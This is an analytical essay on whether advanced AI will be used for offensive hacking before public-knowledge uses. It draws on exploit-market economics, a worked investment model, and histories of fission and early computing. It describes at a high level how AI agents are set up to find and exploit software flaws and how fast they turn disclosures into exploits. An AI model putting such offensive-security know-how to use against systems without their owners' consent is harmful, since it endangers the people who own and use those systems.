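# Offensive hacking or public knowledge: which use of advanced AI comes first

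## What does it mean to ask where AI capability is used first?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code to produce text and code. Developers now run them as agents, which plan a task, run programs, read the results and try again, sometimes for days. An agent can search software for mistakes that would let an attacker take over the computer running it. It can also estimate the chance of a drought, check a minister's claim against the official figures, or read a few thousand medical papers and work out where their findings conflict.

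Uses of advanced AI all draw on the same scarce computing power, money to pay for it, and permission to use the strongest models, so some uses get these early and others wait. The question is whether breaking into computers comes before helping the public find out what is true. This is hard to ask precisely because the two uses overlap and because "first" has several meanings that can give different answers.

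### The uses

Researchers and officials often call AI a dual-use technology. Export law defines the term fairly narrowly. According to EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, dual-use items are items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The EU's list ranges from nuclear materials to information security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early study of the subject, gives a similar definition and a broader one that covers any technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

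The looser meaning of "dual use" is too broad, since it would include a kitchen knife, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. A model that can find flaws in the software on millions of machines clearly meets that standard. A drought forecast mostly doesn't, even if the same model produced it, so the label fits the model better than each of its uses.

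*Offensive use* means using AI to break into, spy on or damage computer systems without the owner's consent. *Defensive use* means using AI to find and repair flaws, or to detect and stop attacks. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, draw the same distinction but apply it more widely, counting fake videos in influence campaigns as offensive too. The narrower sense is enough for a question about hacking. They also argue that, with some exceptions, AI does not inherently favor attack or defense, and that which one it favors depends on how people develop, deploy and control it.

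*Epistemic use* means using AI to help people reach true beliefs. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden lists the activities involved: finding new facts, doing research, making forecasts and spreading information. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay.

An epistemic use of AI doesn't have to be public. If a hedge fund buys an excellent forecast of the wheat harvest and tells no one, that is an epistemic use, but other people learn nothing from it, except perhaps through its effect on wheat prices. A *public-knowledge use* is an epistemic use whose results are open to everyone, not only the buyer. The difference matters politically. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* lists, among the risks of better truth-finding tools, that whoever has the best ones could use the information advantage to gain money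 or political success and then stay ahead.

### A week of a strong model's time

Suppose a week of a strong model's time is for sale and three buyers want it. An intelligence agency wants a way into foreign phones, most of which run the same free video player. The team that maintains the player wants to make it secure. A forecasting charity wants to publish the odds of a cholera outbreak in each district of a country.

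In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for finding security flaws with a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. The agency's engineers could follow the same procedure. They would put the program and its source code in an isolated container, give the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw, and let it work on its own. The model would read the code, guess where a mistake might be, run the program to test the guess, and repeat. It would finish by either reporting that it found nothing or producing a bug report and an input that triggers the flaw.

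If the maintainers had the week instead, they could use the same prompt on the same code and find the same flaw.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) split the work into four tasks in *SoK*, a survey of AI's demonstrated abilities in this field: discovering a flaw, validating it (showing that it is real), patching it, and validating the patch. They write that only patching is mainly defensive, while the other three can serve both attackers and defenders. Validating a patch can help an attacker, presumably because an incomplete fix shows where to look next.

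The two buyers' needs do come apart eventually. *CyberDualEval (2026)*, a test of how models handle security requests that could serve either side, separates three products that a model can make from one flaw:

- A security analysis explains the mistake. For one old flaw in PHP, a programming language, the explanation is that a function handles errors badly and can end up writing outside its allotted memory. That is knowledge, and a reader can't attack anything with it directly.
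- A proof of concept is a minimal input or procedure that makes the fault happen where others can see it.
- An exploit turns the fault into something an attacker wants, such as running their own code on the victim's machine.

Only the agency needs the exploit, but a proof of concept persuades a maintainer that a report is real and is also a good start on an exploit. *CyberDualEval* notes that public code repositories don't use the terms "exploit" and "proof of concept" consistently. So the product often doesn't show which buyer paid for it, and neither does the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme to give vetted defenders stronger tools, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or a break-in.

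The two buyers differ in what they do with the flaw at the end of the week. The agency tells nobody about it, so it remains a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The agency builds an exploit and keeps it until it wants to break into a phone. Nobody has broken into anything yet, but it still makes sense to count a flaw as offensive when somebody hoards it in order to attack.

The maintainers write a fix, ship it, and publish what was wrong. If an outsider had found the flaw, they would customarily have reported it privately and given the maintainers a fixed period, commonly 90 days according to Lbath and colleagues, before publishing the details. Once the details are public, students learn from them, and programmers elsewhere check their own code for the same mistake. The maintainers' work that week was therefore both a defensive use and a public-knowledge use.

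Attackers read the same notices, so disclosing a flaw can also do harm. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Sometimes the public can know that a finding exists without being able to learn what it is. While they wait for fixes, Carlini and colleagues publish cryptographic fingerprints of some of their findings. These short strings reveal nothing about the flaws but will later prove that the researchers had found them.

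This suggests classifying uses by what people do with the result, as the law already does to a degree. The US Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, which covers charges under the main federal hacking statute, tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must, among other things, use the information primarily to promote security. The exemption does not cover someone who looks for holes in order to extort the owner, even if they call it research. European exporters of dual-use goods likewise have to tell the authorities who will use an item and for what.

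As a result, nobody can classify the week's work with certainty on the day it finishes. For example, a government might keep a flaw secret for a year, exploit it, and then report it, using the same result for both offense and defense.

The charity's week of work requires different skills, such as weighing patchy evidence about future events, but the same rule applies. Posting its cholera forecast where anyone can read it is a public-knowledge use. If the charity instead sold the forecast to one drug company under an exclusive contract, that would still be an epistemic use, but not a public one.

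### Four meanings of "first"

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) criticize AI forecasters for conflating three events. First, a capability comes to exist, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people put it to work, and later still it transforms society.

A new technology can take a long time to raise productivity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were common but had hardly any visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around the production line.

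Ability and effect therefore need separate measures. Money and permission, which lie between them, also need their own, since a use can have plenty of one and little of the other, so there are four measures in all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that how the balance between attackers and defenders develops depends partly on choices about research funding and about who may use the models.

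- First by ability: what AI can do earliest.
- First by spending: what gets the most money and computing power.
- First by access: who gets the strongest models earliest.
- First by effect: what changes the world earliest.

Different meanings of "first" can give different answers, as a hypothetical year shows. In January, a developer finishes a model that forecasts epidemics better than any panel of experts but can't break into a well-defended network until an update in August. In February, an intelligence agency budgets $300 million to build attack tools on the model, and a charity budgets $4 million for public forecasts. In March, the developer lets forty software companies use the model to repair their own code, while the agency and the charity wait for the general release in June. By December, a hundred thousand small firms have the model do their bookkeeping, but the agency has not broken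 into any important network and few health ministries have read the forecasts.

In that year, epistemic use came first by ability, offensive use by spending, defensive use by access, and bookkeeping by effect. Two people who agree on all of these facts could still disagree about whether hacking or knowledge "came first" if they use different measures.

The lag between ability and effect may also differ between uses, so two abilities that arrive on the same day could change the world years apart. A break-in takes one capable attacker and doesn't require the victim to adopt anything, while a public forecast has no effect until somebody trusts it enough to act on it.

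The story includes bookkeeping because neither hacking nor public knowledge has to come first. Ordinary commercial work, such as writing software, might come before both. So might AI research, if the companies that build the models use them to build better ones. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches a future in which each of these two comes first, and another in which epistemic tools do.

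This third possibility overlaps with hacking. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a company that pays for a better coding assistant may also be paying for offensive ability it didn't ask for. Commercial coding could then come first in spending even if AI becomes capable of hacking early.

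AI research is hard to classify because it produces knowledge as well as technology. Finnveden distinguishes understanding the world, as in forecasting and policy work, from building new technology, and groups AI research with coding as building. That seems right when a laboratory discovers a better training method and keeps it for its next product. But if the laboratory publishes the method, it also adds to public knowledge.

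### Why the order matters

Forethought argues in general terms that whatever AI transforms first can affect who has power, how people think about AI, and what tools are available when the next transformation happens.

If strong offensive hacking tools come first and let a few states or gangs enter most networks, those groups could steal the next generation of AI models. Frightened governments might respond by restricting strong AI for everyone, including journalists and scientists. Public forecasting tools would then arrive late, and fewer people would be allowed to use them. If good public forecasts come first, software companies and legislators might see the offensive tools coming while there is still time to pay for repairs.

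Finnveden gives two reasons why a good or bad start in epistemic uses might last. First, people who are poor at telling truth from falsehood are also poor at telling which methods would help them, so a bad start can reinforce itself, as can a good one. Second, people may be happy to invest in a new truth-finding method while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, but oppose it once they learn that it will contradict them. However, Forethought warns that the tools that win people's trust early may not deserve it, and that better ones might then struggle to displace them.

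The order of uses matters most if AI develops at a middling speed, so that one use has time to change things before the other begins but people don't have time to reverse those changes. If AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman in a very short time, there is hardly any time in which the order could matter. Forethought doubts this will happen, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and present systems already seem close to the kinds that could power important changes. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI's large effects to take decades. If they are right, a lead of a few months in ability would probably disappear before either use had changed much, although they do not draw that conclusion themselves.

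The order in which AI capabilities are used matters for practical purposes only if people can change it. Forethought thinks it might be pretty malleable, since funders and developers can invest in one kind of tool ahead of another or work to speed up its adoption. Only people who act before the first big change can work on it. Later generations, probably with more attention on the subject and a great deal of AI labor to help them, can work on the changes that follow.

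## Why might hacking attract investment before public knowledge does?

Funders and developers can more easily change which use of AI comes first if they know what determines the order by default. There are four main reasons to expect money to reach hacking before public knowledge. Hackers can tell within minutes whether an exploit works, and the owner of a secret exploit keeps most of its value. States fear falling behind their rivals, and it is easier to sell to a few rich buyers than to millions of people who would each benefit a little.

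All four reasons have some merit, but they mostly favor private uses of AI over public ones. They would support investing in a trader's secret wheat forecast almost as much as in an exploit.

### Ground truth

Developers often improve a model at a task by letting it try many times, scoring the attempts, and training it to do more of whatever scored well. The scoring requires *ground truth*, an independent way to tell whether an answer or action was right. This is easy to get for an exploit because the developer can run the target program on an isolated machine, feed it the exploit, and see whether the attacker's code ran. A computer can repeat this thousands of times a day unsupervised, which helps defenders as well as attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes this tight loop between training and use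 and suggests that AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects in cybersecurity.

Advice on whether to raise a country's minimum wage is harder to test than a hacking attempt. The government raises the wage once, the results take years to appear, and other things change in the meantime. Economists may still disagree afterwards about what the policy did. A developer who wants to train a model on such questions therefore has to rely mostly on human judges to score its answers.

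Finnveden lists four ways that building technology differs from understanding the world. Builders typically get better feedback from experiments, and they can more often use precise mathematical models. Their problems divide more easily into self-contained parts, whereas understanding means combining a lot of messy information from different fields. Understanding also more often requires people to correct for political bias. Hacking resembles building in all four respects, though it isn't among Finnveden's examples. A video player, for instance, is a self-contained program with exact rules, and whether it has a memory error doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

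Finnveden notes exceptions to all four differences, and forecasting is an important one. It counts as understanding, but most forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Finnveden imagines some AI systems writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others answering them, and others marking the answers the next day, which would produce a great deal of training data. Forecasts one to twelve months ahead would produce less, though enough to show which ways of reasoning work best. For forecasts more than a year ahead, developers would have no ground truth to train on and would have to rely on human feedback.

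Developers can partly get around this by, for example, training a model only on text from before 2015, asking it about the following decade, and marking its answers immediately. Finnveden calls this past-casting and reports that it is surprisingly annoying. An article from 2014 may contain a later update that gives the answer away. To avoid this, one research team let its system read only a few websites with reliable dates, so the system couldn't use most of the web.

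Ground truth may matter more as AI takes over research and development. According to Forethought, model quality used to be the main obstacle to better truth-finding tools, but a lack of development effort is now a bigger one. Once AI can do much of the development, Forethought expects computing power, adoption and trust, and ground truth to matter more as bottlenecks.

A shortage of computing power would hold back both hacking and public knowledge. The need for adoption and trust mainly holds back public knowledge, since a hacker needs neither from the victim. Where ground truth is lacking, developers can use human judges, but Forethought points out that these become relatively more expensive as machines do more of the other work. Suppose that improving a policy-advice tool takes $900,000 of programming and experiments and $100,000 of expert judgment. If AI makes the programming and experiments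 ten times cheaper, expert judgment rises from a tenth of the total cost to more than half. The developer of an exploit-writing tool spends hardly anything on expert judgment.

Developers could still build decent truth-finding tools. Forethought thinks most of these tools can become fairly useful by relying on the generally sensible judgment of the underlying models, but that the lack of ground truth will become a problem when developers try to make them excellent.

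A quick test shows that an exploit works on a copy of the program in a laboratory, but the real target may run a different version, notice the intrusion, or have nothing worth stealing. *Cyber Superstorms*, an essay on AI and cyber risk, points out that attackers never exploit some flaws. Quick testing is therefore a good reason to expect AI to become able to write exploits early, but whether anyone pays for those exploits depends on how much they can earn from them.

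### Who keeps the value

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why private investors pay for too little knowledge. Knowledge is often very cheap to pass on. Suppose a laboratory discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Society gains most if every engineer can use the result for free, but then the laboratory earns nothing to cover the cost of the tests. If it tries to sell the result, the first buyer can copy it and resell it for less. Buyers also can't tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

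Patents are only a partial solution. The discovery might lead another inventor to test similar metals, and that inventor should also pay something, as should anyone who benefits from the results. Arrow thought that patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to cover all these payments.

Public knowledge is a *public good*, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. Arrow concluded that private firms would spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that government or another body that doesn't need a profit would have to make up the difference.

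*Funding Scientific Knowledge* (Gans and Murray, 2011) quotes a related argument that the economist Richard Nelson made in 1959. A profit-seeking firm increases its research budget until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of revenue. Other people benefit from the research without paying, so that last dollar produces more than a dollar of value, and society would gain if the firm spent more. If nonprofit laboratories can do the work as cheaply, the fact that firms do any basic research at all is evidence that society should spend more on it.

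Innovators seem to capture only a small share of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes a study by William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators outside farming had captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War. That figure is an average over everything from drugs to software, and drug makers, who have strong patents, may capture a large share. The summary's example of the other extreme is weather forecasting, where the knowledge is in the public domain and nobody can capture the gains.

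An exploit is also information, but it is valuable largely because other people don't know about it. If the software's makers learn of the flaw, they can fix it, so a buyer has a strong reason not to pass copies around, and the seller doesn't need a patent. Arrow observed that without legal protection, the owner of information can keep an effective monopoly only by using it alone, which may not be worth much if other people could use it better. This is less of a problem for an intelligence agency that wants to read foreign phones, because it is already about the best user an exploit could have.

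People who find exploits but have no use for them can sell them to brokers. According to SecurityWeek, firms such as Operation Zero buy exploits and resell them to government agencies or private organizations without informing the software's makers. ForkLog reports that the broker Crowdfense advertises up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and $5 million for Android, and that exclusivity lets brokers pay far more than software makers do. Google paid about $17 million in rewards for reported flaws in all of 2025.

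Brokers' advertised prices exaggerate the reward for secrecy. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, points out that brokers and software companies are buying different things. A company may pay for a single defect, while a government wants a complete chain of exploits that leads from a text message to the phone's contents. Apple does pay up to $2 million for a full chain, but with different obligations attached. Advertised prices are also only offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) separates them from better-documented sales, such as the $900,000 that Azimuth reportedly received for the exploit used on the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

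Exploit buyers also face Arrow's paradox. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, an essay from a New York security firm, compares the trade to a customer who says "bring me a rock" without specifying which rock. Buyers can't inspect an exploit before paying, and it may lose its value during negotiations. The market works anyway, apparently because a few customers value exploits enough to accept the risk.

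Private money pays for a lot of research. Gans and Murray report that American industry's research spending rose from $23 billion in 1962 to more than $200 billion in 2008, while federal spending rose from about $47 billion to more than $85 billion, all in constant dollars. Some of the private money goes to basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarizes the economist Nathan Rosenberg's answer that established firms can afford very long-term investments and quite often do basic research by accident while working on something practical.

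But private funders don't have to publish what they find. Gans and Murray call this the openness gap, as distinct from Arrow's funding gap. When the company Celera announced plans to sequence the human genome, critics called the public genome project redundant. The public project's funders answered that they would release their data quickly and in full, while Celera kept tight control of its own. Both sides were funding an epistemic use, but only the public project was committed to a public-knowledge use.

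Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still defends most of the 1959 article, including its preference for open science, but thinks this kind of economics leaves out a good deal. Nelson no longer regards universities and public laboratories as merely fixes for a market failure, because they have their own traditions and purposes. For AI, the public-good argument is a reason to expect too little private money for open forecasts, but whether anyone else will pay for them depends on which public institutions exist and what their purposes are.

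Terence Kealey, a biochemist, has argued that governments should stay out of science funding. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concedes part of his case but answers that public research has had enormous payoffs in American agriculture and that drug companies rely heavily on it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) also takes the theoretical objections seriously, but finds that the evidence still supports the presumption that private spending is too low. So the argument that firms underinvest when they can't capture all the benefits holds up fairly well for knowledge in general, though the shortfall must vary a lot from field to field.

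### Rivals and rich buyers

Governments don't have to make a profit, so capture alone can't explain why they would pay for hacking first. Rivalry might.

Suppose that two hostile states can each use a year of a strong model's time to produce either open forecasts or attack tools. If both publish forecasts, each gets a benefit of 6, partly from reading the other's. If one builds attack tools while the other publishes, the attacker gets 8, because it can read both its rival's forecasts and its rival's mail, and the publisher gets 1. If both build attack tools, each gets 3. Attack tools bring a larger benefit whatever the other state does (8 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 1), so both states build them and get 3 each instead of 6, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

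The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the lone attacker got only 5, a state that expected its rival to publish would do better to publish as well, and the outcome would depend on whether each state trusted the other to do so. But whatever the numbers, open knowledge is at a disadvantage when states are rivals, because the other side can use it for free. In the 1980s, critics accused Japanese firms of drawing on the world's free science while adding little to it.

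A government that fears falling behind may invest in defense rather than offensive hacking. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, RUSI, a British defense institute, published a commentary on how the UK could minimize its strategic dependence and "stay capable in cyber defence". A worried government might also buy better forecasts and keep them secret. Rivalry therefore gives governments a stronger reason to avoid openness than to invest in hacking.

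Even when nobody is hostile, it is easier to sell to one buyer than to many. Imagine a cholera forecast worth $5 a year to each of ten million people. Its total value is $50 million a year, but no individual will spend an afternoon persuading a legislature to fund it, and collecting $5 from each person might cost more than $5. A seller of exploits needs only one customer, and one official can approve even a large purchase. *Confirmed Historical Prices* records that Mexico's attorney general has disclosed payments totaling $61 million to the Israeli spyware company NSO.

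Having few customers is risky for the seller, too, since there may be nobody else to turn to if one of them says no.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how some of these reasons combine. For every $1 million spent on a use of AI, let the investor's private return be

private return = total value × share captured × chance that success can be verified.

Total value is what the result is worth to everyone who uses it. The share captured is the part the investor could collect. The last factor reflects an assumption that customers pay only if they can check that the product worked. The inputs below are illustrative guesses.

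| Use of $1 million | Total value | Share captured | Chance of verification | Private return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, sold secretly | $4m | 0.9 | 0.9 | $3.24m |
| Public forecasts | $50m | 0.02 | 0.5 | $0.5m |
| Forecasts, sold to one trader | $5m | 0.8 | 0.9 | $3.6m |
| Public forecasts with a public buyer | $50m | 0.2 | 0.5 | $5m |

The public forecasts create more than twelve times as much value as the exploit, but they bring in less than a sixth as much money and lose half the investment. This is mostly because the exploit's seller keeps a share of the value 45 times as large as the share kept from the forecasts. The exploit's chance of being verified is less than twice as high. Even if everyone could verify the public forecasts perfectly, they would only break even.

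The trader's forecasts slightly outperform the exploit. An investor who cared only about money would therefore not prefer hacking to knowledge, but would avoid giving either away.

In the last row, a public buyer changes the result. A group of health ministries might promise $10 million, a fifth of the forecasts' total value, for cholera forecasts that prove accurate. With an even chance of proving them accurate, the forecasters can expect $5 million, and everyone can still read the forecasts for free. The public buyer would need to cover only about 13% of the value to match the exploit.

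This last conclusion depends on a generous assumption that $1 million of spending creates $50 million of value. ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, summarizes a study that estimated the social benefit of a dollar spent on innovation at between $4 and $20. At $20 million of value, public forecasts return $0.2 million without a public buyer and $2 million with one, which is less than the exploit returns. To match the exploit, the ministries would have to pay for nearly a third of the value. But the study covers innovation in general, and an early warning of an epidemic could be worth much more or much less. The captured share of 0.02 is close to Nordhaus's average of 2.2%, but may be too high for forecasts that anyone can read.

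The exploit's $4 million price is also uncertain, falling between the advertised $7 million and a reported sale at $900,000. At the lower price, one exploit per $1 million spent would bring in about $0.73 million and lose money. But costs are falling. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, describes a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. One model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. By September 2026, another could find it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Building a chain that breaks into a phone takes much more than finding one flaw. Still, if $1 million now paid for five exploits at $900,000 each, the return would be back up to about $3.6 million.

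The formula's most serious omission is the harm to victims. If the exploit's buyer used it to do $30 million of damage, the world would be $26 million worse off on these figures, but the seller would still expect $3.24 million. The trader's $5 million may likewise be mostly other traders' losses. The formula also omits rivalry between states, how long investors wait for their money, and how prices change when many people offer the same thing. Finally, it assumes that each $1 million improves only one ability, although money spent on a general coding model can improve several.

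### What pushes the other way

How much of an exploit's value its owner captures depends on keeping the flaw secret, and AI is making that harder. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, before the public fix was available. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

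d'Antoine calls an exploit a "half-day" if it is still secret but lies in software that strong models examine heavily. It has some value left, but the buyer has to assume that it will expire early, or that a rival already has a copy.

This can greatly reduce the exploit's return in the worked example. Suppose that selling an exploit takes six months, and that each month there is a 10% chance that someone else finds the flaw and gets it fixed. The exploit survives to the sale 53% of the time, and the expected return falls from $3.24 million to about $1.7 million. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, survival drops to about 12% and the return to about $0.38 million, which is less than the public forecasts earn with no public buyer. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin considers the extreme case, in which defenders find every flaw and attackers have no zero-days left. He also finds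 it reasonable to expect that each generation of models will keep finding more elaborate flaws, in which case the market would continue with faster turnover.

Attackers also have to pay for more than finding a way in. Ellis describes the value of a vulnerability as the payoff from lasting access, minus the costs of discovering the flaw, chaining exploits together, maintaining them, risking exposure and losing value over time. Mark Dowd, who founded Azimuth, says in Ellis that people "dramatically underestimate maintenance cost", because every software update may break the exploit, so somebody has to check. If maintenance added $500,000 to the $1 million in the example, the return per $1 million spent would fall to $2.16 million.

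Selling stolen access may be a worse business than selling exploits. According to Ellis, a US indictment in March 2025 showed that the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. To bring in $4 million, the company would need to break into 54 accounts at the top price or 400 at the bottom price.

The indictment also shows that hacking carries legal risk. A private attacker with a 10% chance of losing $10 million to fines and seizures should subtract $1 million from the expected return. A state agency acting under its own country's law faces much less legal risk. This difference probably shifts hacking toward governments and their contractors more than legal risk reduces the total amount of hacking.

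The main reason public knowledge might still attract investment is that a huge number of people want answers. These customers are scattered, but subscriptions let a seller charge them at little cost. Ten million people paying $20 a month for an AI system that answers their questions would bring in $2.4 billion a year, far more than Crowdfense's $30 million budget for buying exploits. Arrow mentioned newspapers as one way people already traded information. Forethought thinks investors probably have an appetite for forecasting too, since a good forecaster can point to a track record. Finnveden notes that forecasting never took off among human professionals but expects it to catch on more easily with AI, partly because people already measure AI with numbers.

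But customers would mostly be paying for private answers. Some of the benefit would reach other people, such as when subscribers repeat what they learn, but the company has no reason to publish its best research. It may also have little reason to make the answers true. Finnveden observes that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. A company that trains its model on customer satisfaction could end up with very popular but fairly unreliable answers.

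### What history and data should show

If the availability of ground truth determines which uses of AI come first, AI should become good early at tasks a machine can check, whether they help an attacker or a scientist. It should improve quickly at writing exploits, producing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, and forecasting next week's events, and more slowly at giving policy advice and forecasting the next decade. Equally fast progress in policy advice would be evidence against this explanation.

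If investment depends on whether investors can capture the returns, we should expect private money to go to hacking and knowledge that can be kept secret or limited to paying customers. Open results would then depend on governments, charities, and companies that earn their money from something else. We should also expect private spending on exploits to fall where AI causes them to stay secret for less time. A large private industry that gave away its forecasts and sold nothing alongside them would be hard to reconcile with this explanation.

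If rivalry drives investment, governments should spend more on offense when their rivals do, even if exploits have become less profitable to sell. They should also classify their best forecasting tools along with their attack tools. If investment depends on the number of buyers, a single large public customer should be able to move a field toward open knowledge within a few years, even if the technology doesn't change.

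Ordinary exploits do little to distinguish these explanations, because all four predict early investment in them. Two other cases are more informative. A published proof is easy to check but hard to profit from, while a government that buys a secret policy analysis can keep it to itself but may never be able to check it. If capturing the benefit matters more than being able to check the work, investors should fund the secret analysis first. If being able to check the work matters more, AI should become good at the proof first. Both predictions could hold, because the first is about spending and the second is about ability.

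## Which use came first when earlier technologies could serve both?

Rivalry, secrecy and a few rich buyers should have favored weapons over open knowledge in earlier technologies too. Nuclear fission, electronic computing and rocketry seem to fit that pattern. In each case, armed forces or an intelligence agency put the technology to a major use one to twelve years before its best-known civil use began. But nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen from the air into compounds for fertilizer or explosives, was used for fertilizer first.

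The pattern is weaker than it looks, though. It depends on which civil use one counts, and on which technologies people remember.

### Nuclear fission

Nuclear physics added to public knowledge for years before anyone could make a weapon from it. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr thought in the early 1930s that bombarding atoms with particles was a good way to learn about them, but unlikely to yield useful energy any time soon.

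Just before Christmas 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Each split, or fission, releases energy and usually two more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in turn. Engineers can control this chain reaction to produce steady heat, but if it is left unchecked it can cause an enormous explosion.

War broke out in Europe about eight months later. In October 1939 President Roosevelt approved research on uranium because he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have atomic bombs. The German program made little progress toward a bomb during the war. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Manhattan Project*, the American program had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, more than any other American military project except the B-29 bomber. Its scientists tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, and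 the United States dropped two on Japan that August.

The same reactors could also make radioactive isotopes for research. Isotopes are versions of an element that differ in weight but behave the same way chemically. A biologist can feed a radioactive isotope to a plant and follow it with a Geiger counter. Scientists had done this in the 1930s with isotopes from particle accelerators called cyclotrons, but cyclotrons made only small amounts.

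In 1943 the US military built a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as a pilot plant for making plutonium. When operators put other material among the uranium, neutrons turned part of it into radioactive isotopes. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb project, later estimated that matching the reactor's output of carbon-14 would take a thousand cyclotrons. The reactor's carbon-14 cost about a ten-thousandth as much as carbon-14 from cyclotrons, according to Inside Science's *A Forgotten Legacy*.

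On August 1, 1946, President Truman signed the law that allowed the government to distribute these isotopes. The next day, the bomb project staged its first shipment in front of the reactor, with dozens of newspapermen watching (Creager, 2009, *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*). The shipment was carbon-14 for a cancer hospital in St. Louis (National Park Service, *Oak Ridge X-10*), and Time gave the price as $367 for a millicurie, plus handling. The AEC later sold some isotopes below cost, and from 1948 it gave them away for cancer research and treatment. Oak Ridge had made nearly 20,000 shipments by 1950 and, according to Creager (2013) in *Life Atomic*, almost 64,000 by 1955.

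Melvin Calvin's group at Berkeley was one of the customers. They gave algae carbon dioxide containing carbon-14, killed the algae after different lengths of time, some within seconds, and looked for the compounds that had become radioactive. The sooner a compound became radioactive, the earlier it had to come in the chain of reactions. By 1958 they had worked out every step by which most plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar.

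Foreign scientists had to wait longer. Creager describes an export ban that lasted until the fall of 1947, although none of the banned isotopes could directly help anyone build a bomb. Officials worried that experience with isotopes would help other countries develop atomic energy. They also saw an advantage in selling isotopes abroad, because a well-known foreign physicist who didn't apply for them might be working on something more dangerous.

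Reactor electricity took longer still. Argonne National Laboratory dates it to December 20, 1951, when an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four bulbs. According to Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshot* (2025), the Oak Ridge reactor had already lit a single bulb in September 1948, so the Idaho reactor was first only in producing a usable amount of power. The historian Nestor Herran told Inside Science that isotopes were the only significant civilian use of reactors for more than ten years.

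The bomb therefore came about a year before isotopes and more than six years before usable electricity. But Inside Science reports that the Oak Ridge reactor made some phosphorus-32 for cancer treatment during the war. If any of it reached patients before July 1945, which seems likely, a medical use of the reactor came before the bomb.

### Electronic computing

The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the tables that gunners used to aim. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of a shell that flew for a minute, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds. The first contract, of June 5, 1943, committed $61,700, and later supplements raised this to $486,804.22 (Weik, 1961, *The ENIAC Story*), which was about one four-thousandth of the cost of the atomic bomb.

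ENIAC was finished too late for the war. Its first job was a problem for Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb, rather than a firing table. Its programmers ran the problem on December 10, 1945. The program is still classified, according to APS's *December 1945*, but Fitzpatrick's *Teller's Technical Nemeses* explains its purpose.

The physicist Edward Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb called the Super. An atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Deuterium alone ignites only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers planned to add tritium, an even heavier form that lowers this temperature. They didn't know whether the fuel would lose heat faster than the reaction could supply it. The ENIAC calculation was meant to predict, for various starting temperatures and amounts of tritium,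 whether the reaction would sustain itself and ignite a cylinder of pure deuterium.

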